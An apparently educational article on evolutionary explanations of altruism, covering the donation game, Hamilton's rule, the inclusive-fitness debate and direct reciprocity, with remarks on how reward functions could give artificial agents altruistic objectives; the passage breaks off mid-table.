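# Kin selection, reciprocity and reputation as models for altruistic objectives in artificial agents

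## What does it mean for an agent to care about another's payoff?

Altruism, in its broad sense, is behaviour that benefits someone else but requires whoever performs it to give something up. Evolutionary biologists and game theorists explain it in three main ways. Under kin selection, a gene that makes its bearer help relatives can spread because relatives tend to carry the same gene. Under direct reciprocity, helping benefits the helper because the recipient may later return the help. Under indirect reciprocity, helping benefits the helper because onlookers treat a known helper better. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have used all three explanations to write objectives for artificial agents, to predict whether competing AI systems would help people, and to argue about whether anyone should build an AI that cares about people.

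This work leans on a handful of definitions, and most of them fit inside one small game.

### The donation game

Two players each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to help. Helping reduces the helper's payoff (what the game gives that player) by c and increases the other player's payoff by a larger amount b. A player who "defects", or does not help, loses nothing and still receives b if the other player helps. Let b = 3 and c = 1 from here on. The payoffs are then as follows, with the row player's first.

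| | Other helps | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Help** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A player who considers only their own payoff defects. Defecting brings 3 instead of 2 if the other player helps, and 0 instead of −1 if the other defects. Defection is therefore dominant, meaning it is the better choice whatever the other player does, and the gain is always 1, the cost of helping. Two selfish players end up with 0 each when they could have had 2 each by helping. Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone.

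The donation game is a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) notes that the two diagonals of its matrix have the same sum (here 2 + 0 and 3 − 1), which is not true of Prisoner's Dilemmas in general. Helping therefore lowers a player's own payoff by the same amount whether the other player helps or defects. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) treats the game as the benchmark for models of how cooperation evolves. In this game, the average payoff as a share of b − c is the percentage of cooperation. With b = 3 and c = 1, an average payoff of 1 means that players help half the time.

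### Putting a weight on the other's payoff

The usual way to model a player who is not selfish is to leave the game alone and change what the player maximises. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, uses the simplest form:

utility = own payoff + α × other's payoff

Utility is whatever the agent's choices maximise, and α is the weight the agent gives to the other's payoff. At α = 0 the agent is selfish, and at α = 1 it values the other's payoff as much as its own.

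Helping lowers the agent's own payoff by c and raises the other's by b, so it changes the agent's utility by αb − c. Helping is the dominant choice when αb > c. With b = 3 and c = 1 the threshold is α = 1/3. An agent with α = 1/2 has these utilities:

| | Other helps | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Help** | 2 + 1 = 3 | −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 |
| **Defect** | 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 | 0 |

Helping wins in both columns. At α = 1/4 it loses in both, by a quarter of a unit each time. (Hamilton's rule, the condition under which natural selection favours helping relatives, has the same shape, with relatedness in the place of α.)

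In the donation game, unlike in some other Prisoner's Dilemmas, the agent can decide whether to help without predicting what the other will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* illustrates the Prisoner's Dilemma with these payoffs: 11 each for two altruists, 5 each for two selfish players, and 20 for a selfish player who meets an altruist, who gets 0. Under the same utility formula, a player helps a selfish partner if α is above 1/3, but helps an altruist only if α is above 9/11. A player with α = 1/2 would therefore help a selfish partner and exploit an altruist, which few people would call moderately caring. This happens because exploiting an altruist yields so much more than cooperating with one, 20 instead of 11.

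The threshold for helping also changes with the benefit b, which in *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* (2026) depends on the state of a shared resource. If b fell from 3 to 2, an agent with α = 0.4 would stop helping, even though its concern for the other had not changed.

Papers scale the weight on others' payoffs differently, so their thresholds are not directly comparable. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011) adds α times everyone's total welfare to the player's own payoff. Helping in the same game then changes the player's utility by α(3 − 1) − 1, and the threshold becomes 1/2. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) first takes logarithms of the payoffs, which must be positive, so the donation game has to start from some base payment. Mutual help becomes an equilibrium at α ≈ 0.16 if each player begins with 2, and at α ≈ 0.20 if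 each begins with 3. Under the plain weighted sum, the base payment does not affect the threshold.

### Payoff, fitness, reward and utility

Payoff, utility, fitness and reward are easy to confuse. Payoff and utility are defined above. Fitness is reproductive success, usually the expected number of offspring. Reward is the number a learning agent receives during training.

Biologists often write payoffs in units of fitness, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma with 11s and 20s, which makes payoff and fitness the same by definition. This definition is harder to maintain outside a payoff matrix. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) equates the two in simple games, but has to construct a separate fitness formula for agents that must survive and replicate in a simulated world.

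A creature's utility differs from its fitness whenever it wants something that does not help it reproduce. Parents who adopt instead of having biological children lower their fitness to get what they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Evolution of Altruism* adds the example of a taste for fatty food, which once helped people survive but now mostly does not, and suggests that donating to children in a distant country may have a similar history.

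The distinction between fitness and reward is less obvious. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) tried to separate the two computationally. They fixed a fitness function and a range of environments, then searched exhaustively through possible reward functions for the one whose learners ended up fittest. *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (2021) reports that the best reward could differ from the fitness function and still be advantageous. A survey, *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023), explains why: in a task with a hungry and thirsty agent, the optimal reward reflected regularities of the environment and of the agent's interactions with it. Selection for offspring alone can therefore favour learners that pursue something else.

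*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines a reward function as aligned with evolution if maximising the reward also maximises fitness. Evolution approaches such alignment only slowly, and when agents evolve together there may be no fixed point to approach, because each agent's fitness depends on what the others do.

### Two meanings of altruism

Biological altruism is behaviour that lowers the actor's fitness and raises another's, whatever the actor's motive. Psychological altruism is wanting another's good for its own sake, regardless of any effect on fitness.

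A sterile worker ant is the extreme case of biological altruism. It leaves no offspring, so its personal fitness is zero, and it spends its life feeding larvae and defending the nest for the queen. Presumably it has no conscious intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore argues that calling the ant "really selfish" makes as little sense as calling it kind.

Psychological altruism without biological altruism is just as easy to find. A mother who loves her child for the child's own sake usually raises her own fitness by looking after it. The motive doesn't require any sacrifice either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* gives the example of someone who is too ill to go to the theatre and calls the box office so that a stranger can use the ticket.

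A person who helps only for praise can be a biological altruist without being a psychological one. They are a biological altruist if helping leaves them with fewer children and someone else with more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes the account most philosophers use, in which psychological altruism depends on a person's ultimate desires, those they do not hold as a means to something further. This person's ultimate desire is for praise, and they want to improve the other's welfare only as a means to it.

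The donation game shows why concern for another's payoff is hard to detect. Suppose everyone who helps in public receives praise, which is worth 1.5 to a player with α = 0. That player gains 1.5 from helping and loses 1. A player with α = 1/2 and no interest in praise has the same gain and loss, because half of the recipient's benefit of 3 is 1.5. Both players therefore help in public, but only the second helps in private, where there is no praise.

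Fultz and colleagues ran a version of this test in 1986. Students read notes from a lonely newcomer called Janet. Some were told to imagine how she felt and others to stay objective. They could then offer her some of their time. Half believed that nobody would know what they decided, and half believed that Janet and the experimenter would both know. If fear of disapproval explained why empathy leads to helping, empathy should have increased helping only when others would know the choice, but it did so in both conditions. This counts against one selfish explanation but not against others, such as the wish to feel good about oneself, which could motivate people to help even in secret.

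The weight α describes a pattern of choices but does not explain it. Clavien and Chapuisat, whose review the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, use a separate term, "preference altruism", for acting on a preference for others' welfare at some cost to oneself, whether or not that preference serves a further end. Much work in economics and game theory uses "altruism" in this weaker sense.

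How the desire arose may also matter. Piccinini and Schulz argue that if an organism acquired a desire for another's good because having that desire brought rewards, the desire is altruistic only in a "non-classical" way. If they are right, the label would fit many artificial agents, because those agents acquire their dispositions through reward.

### What selection does to a helper

Whether helping persists in a population is a question about fitness, whatever the helpers want. The standard test is evolutionary stability, which Maynard Smith and Price introduced in 1973: a strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once common, no rare alternative can invade it. Write π(x | y) for the payoff of playing x against y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives the formal condition. Strategy σ is stable if, for every alternative μ, either

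π(σ | σ) > π(μ | σ),

or those two are equal and π(σ | μ) > π(μ | μ). The second clause covers mutants that do equally well against the common type, and could otherwise drift upwards in number until they began to meet one another.

If payoffs in the donation game count as fitness and players meet at random, defection is stable, because a rare helper among defectors gets −1 while the defectors get 0. Helping is not stable, because a rare defector among helpers gets 3 while the helpers get 2.

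The replicator dynamics, equations in which each type's share of the population grows or shrinks according to how its fitness compares with the average, show this decline. Suppose 90% of a population help and everyone has a base fitness of 10. Helpers average 10 + 0.9 × 3 − 1 = 11.7 and defectors 12.7, for a population average of 11.8. In the next generation helpers make up 0.9 × 11.7 / 11.8, or about 89.2%. Defectors' fitness is always 1 higher, so the share of helpers keeps falling towards zero, and the average payoff falls from 1.8 towards 0. Selection here reduces the population's welfare rather than maximising it.

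A single agent with α = 1/2 among defectors will help, because helping gives it a utility of 0.5 and defecting gives it 0. But helping also lowers its fitness by 1, and the extra utility has no effect on how many descendants it leaves. Such preferences can survive selection only if something else makes up the loss, such as a tendency for helpers to meet other helpers.

### Reward, policy and the designer's freedom

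Artificial agents mostly get their dispositions from training. In reinforcement learning, an agent has a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The agent acts and receives a reward, and the training algorithm makes the actions that brought more reward more probable. After many rounds, the policy settles on the actions that bring the most reward.

Suppose an agent starts out helping half the time in one-off donation games, where helping lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. If its reward is its own payoff, rounds in which it helps score 1 lower on average than rounds in which it doesn't, so training pushes its probability of helping towards zero. If its reward is its own payoff plus half the other player's, helping scores 0.5 higher on average, and the probability rises towards one. The difference comes from the reward function,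 since the game and the training algorithm are the same in both runs.

An agent can also care about another's payoff by keeping it above a minimum, rather than by giving it a weight. Hamidi and Deacon (2025) argue in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that many biological goals are minimum conditions to satisfy, such as finding food while keeping risk within bounds, and that a single reward number cannot represent some of them. In the donation game, suppose the other player always helps, and the agent maximizes its own payoff provided the other does not lose on average. If the agent helps with probability q, the other averages 3q − 1 and the agent 3 − q, so the best policy is to help with probability 1/3. No weight α makes this the only best policy. When α is below 1/3 the agent never helps, when it is above 1/3 the agent always helps, and at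 1/3 every policy scores the same.

Hamidi and Deacon also note that an engineer provides the reward function in AI research, while animals' motivation comes from evolution. Most later arguments depend on this difference. A designer can write any objective, including ones that natural selection would eliminate. For example, an agent with α = 1/2 disappears from a randomly mixed population because it loses 1 unit per encounter, but a company could run a million copies of it at a loss for as long as it liked. The designer could also put full weight on the payoffs of human strangers and none on the agent's own, without any kinship or repayment.

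That freedom applies to the reward, but the agent's utility may differ from it. Many learning agents choose among plans using a value function, a learned estimate of how much reward a plan will bring. According to *Reward Function Design*, a forum post, training shapes this estimate to approximate the true reward, but the two diverge in situations unlike those in training. An agent that practised the donation game with only one sort of partner could have a reward function with α = 1/2 for everybody and still treat an unfamiliar partner as if α were zero.

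## When does natural selection favour helping relatives?

Helpers become less common when individuals meet at random. But a helper's sister is more likely than a stranger to be a helper herself, so when individuals help their relatives, more of the help goes to others who carry the gene for helping.

In 1955 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane described a hypothetical rare gene that makes people jump into a flooded river to save a drowning child, at a one-in-ten risk of drowning themselves. If the child is the rescuer's own child, brother or sister, the child has an even chance of carrying the gene too. On average, ten such rescues save five copies of the gene and lose one, while ten rescues of nephews save only two and a half for the same loss.

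Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, built a general model of such interactions between relatives. Biologists now call his condition Hamilton's rule. Selection favours helping when

rb > c

where c is the helper's loss of fitness, b is the recipient's gain, and r is the relatedness between them.

### Deriving the rule

The derivation below follows van Veelen (2025), *The general version of Hamilton’s rule*, and starts from an equation that George Price published in 1970.

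Give each individual a score p, which is 1 if it carries the gene for helping and 0 if it doesn't. Let q be its partner's score and w its number of offspring, and let a bar over a letter mean the population average. Price's equation is

w̄Δp̄ = Cov(w, p) + E(wΔp)

The left side is the change in the share of helpers over one generation, multiplied by average fitness. The covariance is positive if carriers have more offspring than non-carriers. The last term covers any differences between parents and the offspring or genes they pass on. It is zero, leaving only the covariance, if offspring are exact copies of their parents or, in a large sexual population, if each version of a gene has an equal chance of getting into a sperm or egg.

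If the payoffs of the donation game count as fitness, an individual's number of offspring is

w = base fitness − cp + bq + chance

Chance and base fitness do not covary with p, so they drop out:

Cov(w, p) = −c Var(p) + b Cov(p, q)

Now define r as Cov(p, q) / Var(p). Dividing and multiplying by Var(p) gives

w̄Δp̄ = (rb − c) Var(p)

The variance is positive as long as the population contains both helpers and defectors. The share of helpers therefore rises when rb > c and falls when rb < c.

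With b = 3 and c = 1, the break-even relatedness is 1/3. The table uses the previous section's population, with 90% helpers and a base fitness of 10, and varies only who plays with whom.

| Partner | r | rb − c | Helpers in the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 1 | 2 | 91.5% |
| Full sibling | 1/2 | 0.5 | 90.4% |
| Half-sibling | 1/4 | −0.25 | 89.8% |
| Random member | 0 | −1 | 89.2% |

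Average fitness in the first generation is 11.8 in every row, because the same number of individuals help. Among full siblings, 95% of helpers have a partner who helps, compared with 45% of defectors, so helpers average 11.85 offspring and defectors 11.35.

An agent chooses to help when α is above the same break-even value of 1/3. In models of evolving preferences, though, selection can produce agents whose α differs from r.

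Hamilton called the quantity that selection tends to increase "inclusive fitness". It is an individual's own offspring, minus the effects of its social environment, plus the effects it has on others, each multiplied by relatedness. When two half-siblings help each other, the inclusive-fitness effect of helping is −1 + 3/4, or −0.25, which agrees with the table. The 3 units the helper receives are excluded because they result from the other sibling's behaviour. Including them would give 2.75 and wrongly imply that selection favours helping.

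Biologists still disagree about how to calculate inclusive fitness. Fromhage and Jennions have proposed "folk inclusive fitness", which adds the help an individual receives back into the total. Wild and West (2026) reply in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* that this new total does not by itself predict the direction of selection, and that only unusual features of an individual's social environment need to be removed from the calculation.

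### Relatedness is a comparison with the average

Any two people share more than 99% of their DNA. If r were the share of genes in common, then with b = 3 and c = 1, rb − c would be about 0.99 × 3 − 1 = 1.97 for any pair of strangers, and selection would favour helping everybody. The anthropologist Sherwood Washburn made an argument of this kind against kin selection in the 1970s, a mistake now called Washburn's fallacy.

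For a gene that an individual either has or lacks, the r in the derivation is the chance that a carrier's partner is a carrier, minus the chance that a non-carrier's partner is one. Suppose 99% of a population carry the gene for helping. In random pairs, helpers and defectors both have a 99% chance of meeting a helper, so r is 0. Helpers get no more help than defectors and still bear the cost of helping. In pairs of full siblings, the chances are 99.5% for helpers and 49.5% for defectors, so r is 1/2.

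Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson (2010), in *The evolution of eusociality*, give the same comparison as a formula, although they are critics of the theory:

R = (Q − Q̄) / (1 − Q̄)

Here Q is the average genetic similarity between individuals who interact, and Q̄ is the average across the population. If both are 0.99, R is 0. If siblings in that population have a similarity of 0.995, R is 0.005 / 0.01, or 1/2. High similarity throughout the species does not affect the result.

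Relatedness can also be negative, when an individual's partner is less similar to it than average. If Q is 0.7 and Q̄ is 0.8, R is −1/2. Selection can then favour spite, which lowers the fitness of both the actor and the victim. If the actor loses 1 unit of fitness to reduce such a partner's fitness by 3, the inclusive-fitness effect is (−1/2)(−3) − 1 = 0.5. The gene for spite spreads because the victims mostly lack it, and their losses leave more room for carriers.

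Negative relatedness is usually close to zero. An individual that picks its victims at random from the rest of a population of N has an average relatedness to them of −1/(N − 1). This is −1/2 in a population of three but only −0.01 in a population of 101, where selection would favour spite only if the victim lost more than 100 times as much fitness as the actor. Spite in larger populations requires a way to single out genetically dissimilar victims. In some bacteria, a cell bursts and releases a toxin that kills competing strains but not the cell's clone-mates, which carry a gene that makes them immune.

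### How helpers come to meet helpers

The derivation requires a positive covariance between p and q, whatever its cause. Biologists call this tendency for similar individuals to interact "assortment", and it can arise in several ways.

Kin recognition lets an animal help its relatives and not others. Suppose each act of help lowers the helper's fitness by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3, and half of the animal's neighbours are full siblings while the rest are unrelated. Average relatedness is then 1/4, so helping all neighbours changes the helper's inclusive fitness by −0.25 per act, while helping only siblings changes it by +0.5. The animal doesn't have to detect genes to do this. A rule such as "feed whatever is in the nest" is enough when the nest normally contains relatives, though cuckoos exploit it.

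A "green beard" gene would produce assortment without family ties. It would give its bearers a visible mark, such as a green beard, and make them help anyone else with the mark. Two strangers with green beards would have a relatedness of 1 for that gene. *The inclusive fitness controversy* notes that the most general form of Hamilton's rule covers such cases, even though they don't involve kinship in the ordinary sense.

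Green beards are vulnerable to cheating. A mutant that grows the beard but never helps receives 3 from each bearded partner without losing 1 itself. A second problem is that the helper's other genes are no more likely than average to be in the recipient. Helping reduces their transmission with no compensating gain, so selection favours any of them that suppresses it. Helping relatives avoids this second problem because common ancestry makes them similar across the whole genome.

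The third route is limited dispersal. If young animals settle near their birthplace, neighbours tend to be relatives, so even indiscriminate help goes mostly to kin. Hamilton thought this might be a general explanation for altruism, but related neighbours also compete with each other for food and space.

### When relatives compete

In some models, this competition cancels the whole advantage of living near relatives. Van Veelen credits the discovery of this "cancellation effect" to two 1992 papers, one by Taylor and one by Wilson, Pollock and Dugatkin.

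In a small example, asexual animals live at sites with room for two adults each. The adults breed and die, about 18% of the young move to other sites, and the rest stay. All the young at a site then compete for its two places. The relatedness between the two adults at a site settles at 1/2.

An adult that helps the other has 1 fewer offspring, and the other has 3 more. Without competition the effect would be −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, as with full siblings. But the site now produces two extra young for the same two places.

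About 82% of the extra young stay, and about 82% of the competitors they displace were also born at the site. The average relatedness of these locally born competitors to the helper is 3/4, since half are its own young (relatedness 1) and half are its neighbour's (relatedness 1/2). Displacement therefore subtracts 2 × 0.82 × 0.82 × 3/4, or about 1, from the effect of helping. The total effect is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so selection acts against helping.

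A different dispersal rate would not rescue it. Two adults at a site are related only if both stayed where they were born, so their relatedness is also 0.82 × 0.82 × 3/4. Each extra offspring thus costs the helper exactly r in displaced relatives. The general result is

−c + rb − r(b − c) = −c(1 − r)

which is negative for any r below 1, however large b is. Reducing dispersal makes neighbours more closely related, but it increases competition between relatives by the same amount.

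Hamilton's rule still holds in this example. Here b and c count offspring before competition, whereas the rule requires effects on fitness over the whole life cycle. The cancellation also depends on where the young compete. If the extra young competed across the whole population, they would mostly displace strangers, and selection would favour helping again.

Local competition can make leaving home a form of altruism. In Wild and West's model, each animal that disperses dies with probability μ, but its departure frees space for relatives. If a site supports only one asexual adult, all the young born there are clones, and the equilibrium dispersal rate is 1/(1 + μ). For example, if half of the dispersers die, two-thirds of the young still leave.

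Kay, Keller and Lehmann re-examined published models in 2020 and concluded that population structure favours altruism only when it creates relatedness that satisfies Hamilton's rule, according to *How does altruism evolve?*, a post by the biologist Jerry Coyne on the blog Why Evolution Is True. Some researchers have argued that population structure can favour altruism without relatedness.

### Tests in animals and people

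Red squirrels in the Yukon live alone, but females occasionally adopt orphaned pups. In 2010 Gorrell and colleagues estimated the cost of adoption as the fall in the litter's chance of survival when one more pup joined it, and the benefit as the rise in the orphan's chance. The cost depended on how many pups the female already had, so the relatedness required for adoption also varied with litter size. For example, if adoption raised an orphan's chance of survival by 0.4, selection would favour taking in a niece (r = 1/4) only if the expected loss to the female's own litter was less than 0.1 of a pup.

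Females adopted an orphan whenever rb exceeded c and never when rb was less than c. A single female raising an unrelated orphan would have contradicted this pattern. However, adoption is rare in this species, and the researchers had only a few cases.

In one experiment, British and South African Zulu participants held a painful position like a skier's crouch, and the longer they held it, the more money or food a chosen relative received. Participants held it longer for parents and siblings than for grandparents, nieces and nephews, and longer for these than for more distant relatives. This shows that people will endure more pain for closer relatives, but pain does not measure lost offspring, and people usually know their closest relatives best.

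The strongest quantitative evidence concerns the ratio of sons to daughters that mothers produce. In some insects, brothers compete to mate with the females born around them, so a mother's extra sons mostly take matings from her other sons. If n mothers lay eggs in one place, the best proportion of sons in the simplest model (Hamilton, 1967) is (n − 1)/2n, which is 25% for two mothers and 45% for ten. Frank (2013) describes in his history of the field how work on sex ratios and dispersal improved the theory.

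Abbot, Abe and colleagues (2011), in *Inclusive fitness theory and eusociality*, report that the theory has explained up to 96% of the variation in sex ratios across species and 66% within species, compared with an average of 5.4% for studies in ecology and evolution. This comparison favours the theory because it sets its best results against an average, but 96% is still remarkable for a theory about animal behaviour. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* found that Hamilton's rule also made accurate predictions in simulated robots when several of its usual assumptions failed.

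### The dispute over insect societies

Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson wanted biologists to abandon inclusive fitness. They were writing about eusociality, in which some members of a society, such as an ant or termite colony, give up most or all reproduction to raise the young of others.

Part of their case concerned a failed prediction about ants, bees and wasps. In these insects, males develop from unfertilised eggs and have only one set of genes. Full sisters therefore inherit identical genes from their father and share half of those from their mother, which gives them a relatedness of 3/4. A female's relatedness to her own daughters is only 1/2. This difference seemed to explain why so many of these species have workers that raise sisters.

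But termites have workers and lack this genetic system, as do some mole rats, shrimps and beetles. Conversely, Nowak and colleagues point to about 70,000 known species of parasitoid wasps and their relatives that have the system, none of them eusocial. The prediction was also weaker than it looked, because a female's relatedness to her brothers is only 1/4. A worker that raises equal numbers of brothers and sisters has an average relatedness of 1/2 to them, the same as to her own young.

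Nowak and colleagues proposed that eusociality begins with a nest that is valuable, easy to defend and close to food. In their account, families stay together around the nest, so high relatedness is a consequence of eusociality, not its cause.

In March 2011, *Nature* published five critical replies and a response to them (Why Evolution Is True, *Big dust-up about kin selection*, 2011). In one reply, Abbot and 136 co-authors agreed that the unusual genetics of ants and bees might matter little, but argued that inclusive fitness explains why eusociality has evolved only in monogamous lineages.

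Natural selection favours helping siblings more readily when the mother mates with only one male. A worker's relatedness to her siblings then averages 1/2, the same as to her own offspring, so she needs to raise only slightly more siblings than the offspring she gives up. If the mother mates with many males, most of the siblings are half-siblings, with a relatedness of 1/4 in species with ordinary genetics, and the worker has to raise more than two half-siblings for each offspring she gives up. Monogamy and a safe nest could both matter, since the nest could be why workers can raise more young together than alone.

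Liao, Rong and Queller (2015), in *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality*, then objected that offspring in the 2010 paper's model stayed to help with a fixed probability, whether or not the colony needed workers. Many workers therefore wasted their effort, which made eusociality look harder to evolve than it might be. Liao and colleagues also tested rules under which offspring stayed only while the colony was small. Nowak and Allen (2015), in *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant*, replied that their critics had modelled hypothetical behaviour that had no bearing on how eusociality evolved.

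### Is the rule general?

Nowak and colleagues also objected on mathematical grounds. They noted that many models of cooperation produce a condition of the form "something > c/b", but the "something" is usually not relatedness. They argued that inclusive fitness calculations work only if selection is weak, individuals interact in pairs, their effects simply add up, and the population has a special structure. Abbot and colleagues denied that the theory needs any of these assumptions, and called it "as general as the genetical theory of natural selection itself".

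Both sides accept Hamilton's rule for the donation game, where the effects of helping add up. They disagree about what b and c mean when the effects interact. Suppose half-siblings (r = 1/4) play the game with b = 3 and c = 1, but each gets a bonus of 0.4 if both help. Helping then spreads only if more than half the population already helps, because the bonus is rare when there are few helpers. If b and c were held fixed at 3 and 1, Hamilton's rule would predict that helping declines no matter how common it is.

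Supporters of the general rule avoid this by redefining the benefit b and the cost c. They fit a straight-line regression of individuals' fitness on their own genes and their partners' genes, and use the slopes as b and c. In the example, this gives the following results.

| Share helping | Regression benefit | Regression cost | r × benefit | Share of helpers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.10 | 0.90 | 0.78 | falls |
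| 50% | 3.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | unchanged |
| 90% | 3.30 | 0.70 | 0.82 | rises |

The rule now predicts the correct direction in every row, but the benefit and cost change with the number of helpers, even though the game stays the same.

Nowak, McAvoy and colleagues criticised this version of the rule in *The general form of Hamilton's rule makes no predictions* (2017). The summary of a related Broad Institute talk, *Hamilton's rule makes no prediction and cannot be tested empirically*, describes the rule as a relationship between regression slopes that holds for any suitable data, biological or not. To calculate the slopes, a researcher must already know how many offspring each individual had, and therefore whether the gene spread.

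The slopes are also hard to interpret as causal effects. In *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule*, Okasha and Martens (2016) found in a simple model that the cost an experimenter would measure by intervening differed from the regression cost. The two also differ in the half-sibling example. When 10% help, an experimenter who changed the behaviour of randomly chosen individuals, but not that of their partners, would find an average cost of 0.96, while the regression cost is 0.90.

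One response is to treat the simple rule as an approximation, as *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* does in its title. van Veelen's 2025 paper instead adds terms to the rule. For a game with a bonus when both players help, the condition becomes

r₀₁b₀₁ + r₁₁b₁₁ > c

The first term is the usual product of relatedness and benefit. In the second term, b₁₁ is the bonus, and r₁₁ = r + (1 − r)p̄ is the chance that a helper's partner also helps. In the half-sibling example, c stays at 1, while the left side rises from 0.88 when 10% help to 1 when 50% help and 1.12 when 90% help.

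van Veelen shows that his rule, the regression version and even a rule with no social term at all are equally general, in that each always gives the right direction of selection. Generality is therefore no reason to prefer the regression version. He illustrates this with artificial data in which fitness depends on the square of a genetic score and not on the score itself. A straight-line fit gave a slope of 0.984 where the true linear effect was 0, yet the Price equation based on that fit still held exactly.

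His own criterion is that b and c should stay constant as the population changes, which matters for prediction. A biologist who measured the regression values of 3.10 and 0.90 in a population with 10% helpers and assumed they were constant would expect helping to decline at any frequency. One who measured the three constants 3, 1 and 0.4 could work out that helping spreads once more than half the population helps.

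van Veelen draws a harsh conclusion about fieldwork. Replying to reviewers, he writes that all 12 studies in a 2014 review of explicit tests of Hamilton's rule assumed that the regression version could fail, which it can't. An earlier paper of his, *Can Hamilton’s rule be violated?*, describes the usual procedure: researchers take a behaviour that already exists, estimate r, b and c, and check whether rb exceeds c. The sex-ratio results escape this criticism, because there the theory predicts a particular proportion of sons, and a mother could produce a different one.

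In the reviews of van Veelen's paper published by *eLife*, one reviewer called it a possible "big step towards reconciliation" but doubted that field biologists could estimate so many extra terms, when they rarely measure even the three in the standard rule. Another largely agreed with the conclusions but objected to the idea that a "true model" generates the data in a real population. This reviewer added that many users of the Price equation say they are only describing a population, not inferring anything about it, but thought that defence fails once they write about "benefits", "costs" and predictions.

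The third reviewer rejected the premise, arguing that the slope in the Price equation is just a covariance divided by a variance and so doesn't assume that effects are linear. On this view, van Veelen had tried to improve the fit of a result that was already exact. The reviewer is right about the direction of selection, but this doesn't answer van Veelen's objection that the slopes cannot be carried over to a population with a different share of helpers. The second reviewer later agreed with van Veelen on this point, and the third did not comment on the revised paper.

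In the University of Amsterdam's *The science of sacrifice* (2025), van Veelen says his result closes the debate. Allen claims less for it in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation* (2025), although he co-wrote the 2017 attack on the regression version. He points out that van Veelen's method, too, requires knowing the outcome of selection in advance, and that its advantage is that it describes that outcome with meaningful numbers.

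## When does it pay to help someone who can return the favour?

Hamilton's rule doesn't explain why an animal would help a non-relative, since r is 0. Yet cleaner fish remove parasites from larger fish of other species, and people help their friends. Trivers (1971), in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism*, explained such cases by the return of favours. Helping can spread among non-relatives if selection works against cheats, who accept help but don't return it. According to *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, Trivers's conditions include a high chance that the two individuals will meet again, and help that takes little from the giver but is valuable to the receiver.

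In 1981 Robert Axelrod and Hamilton analysed this idea as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

### The repeated donation game

Two players play the donation game, and after each round they play another with probability δ, the continuation probability. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), so they play ten rounds on average when δ = 0.9.

Suppose one player uses a strategy called Grim: help until the partner defects, then never help again. If the partner always helps, its expected total payoff is

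(b − c) / (1 − δ)

If the partner defects at once, it gets b in the first round and nothing afterwards. Waiting before defecting doesn't change the comparison, because the expected future looks the same after every round. Helping is therefore at least as good as defecting when

(b − c) / (1 − δ) ≥ b

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives b − c ≥ b − δb, which simplifies to

δb ≥ c

With b = 3 and c = 1, δ must be at least 1/3, which means an average of only one and a half rounds. The condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with δ in place of r.

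Tit-for-tat has the same threshold, although its punishment is milder. It helps in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. A partner who defects once and then goes back to helping saves 1 now and misses out on 3 in the next round, if there is one. The expected loss is 3δ, which exceeds the saving when δ is above 1/3.

The condition explains why two reciprocators would keep helping each other, but not how helping would begin. If everyone always defects, a lone helper only loses. If some of the population play tit-for-tat and the rest always defect, the tit-for-tat players earn more than the defectors when their share of the population is above the threshold in the last column below.

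| δ | Expected rounds | Always helping a reciprocator | Always defecting against one | Reciprocators needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 3 | no share is enough |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 20 | 3 | 6% |

In long games, a few reciprocators can invade a population of defectors if they meet each other slightly more than 6% of the time.

### Tit-for-tat and the cost of a mistake

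Tit-for-tat became famous through two tournaments in which Axelrod ran computer programs against each other in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The first had 14 entrants and the second 62. In the second, each game continued after every round with probability 0.99654, which gives an average of about 289 rounds. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won both tournaments. It was the shortest program and never outscored an individual opponent, but it had the highest average score. The result depended partly on which programs entered. *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity* (Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak, 2018) points out that "tit-for-two-tats", which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament had anyone entered it.

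Axelrod and Hamilton concluded that tit-for-tat is evolutionarily stable, but Bendor and Swistak (1995), in *Types of evolutionary stability and the problem of cooperation*, note that other researchers disagreed. Tit-for-tat is not stable under the formal definition. In a population of tit-for-tat players, someone who always helps earns as much as everyone else, so unconditional helpers can become more common by chance. Defectors can then invade by exploiting them. Always defecting has a similar weakness, because a version of tit-for-tat that defects in the first round does equally well among defectors and can then allow more cooperative strategies to spread. In simulations, periods of cooperation and defection therefore alternate.

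Mistakes do more immediate damage. In the table, both players use tit-for-tat, and A defects by accident in round 2.

| Round | A | B | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | helps | helps | 2, 2 |
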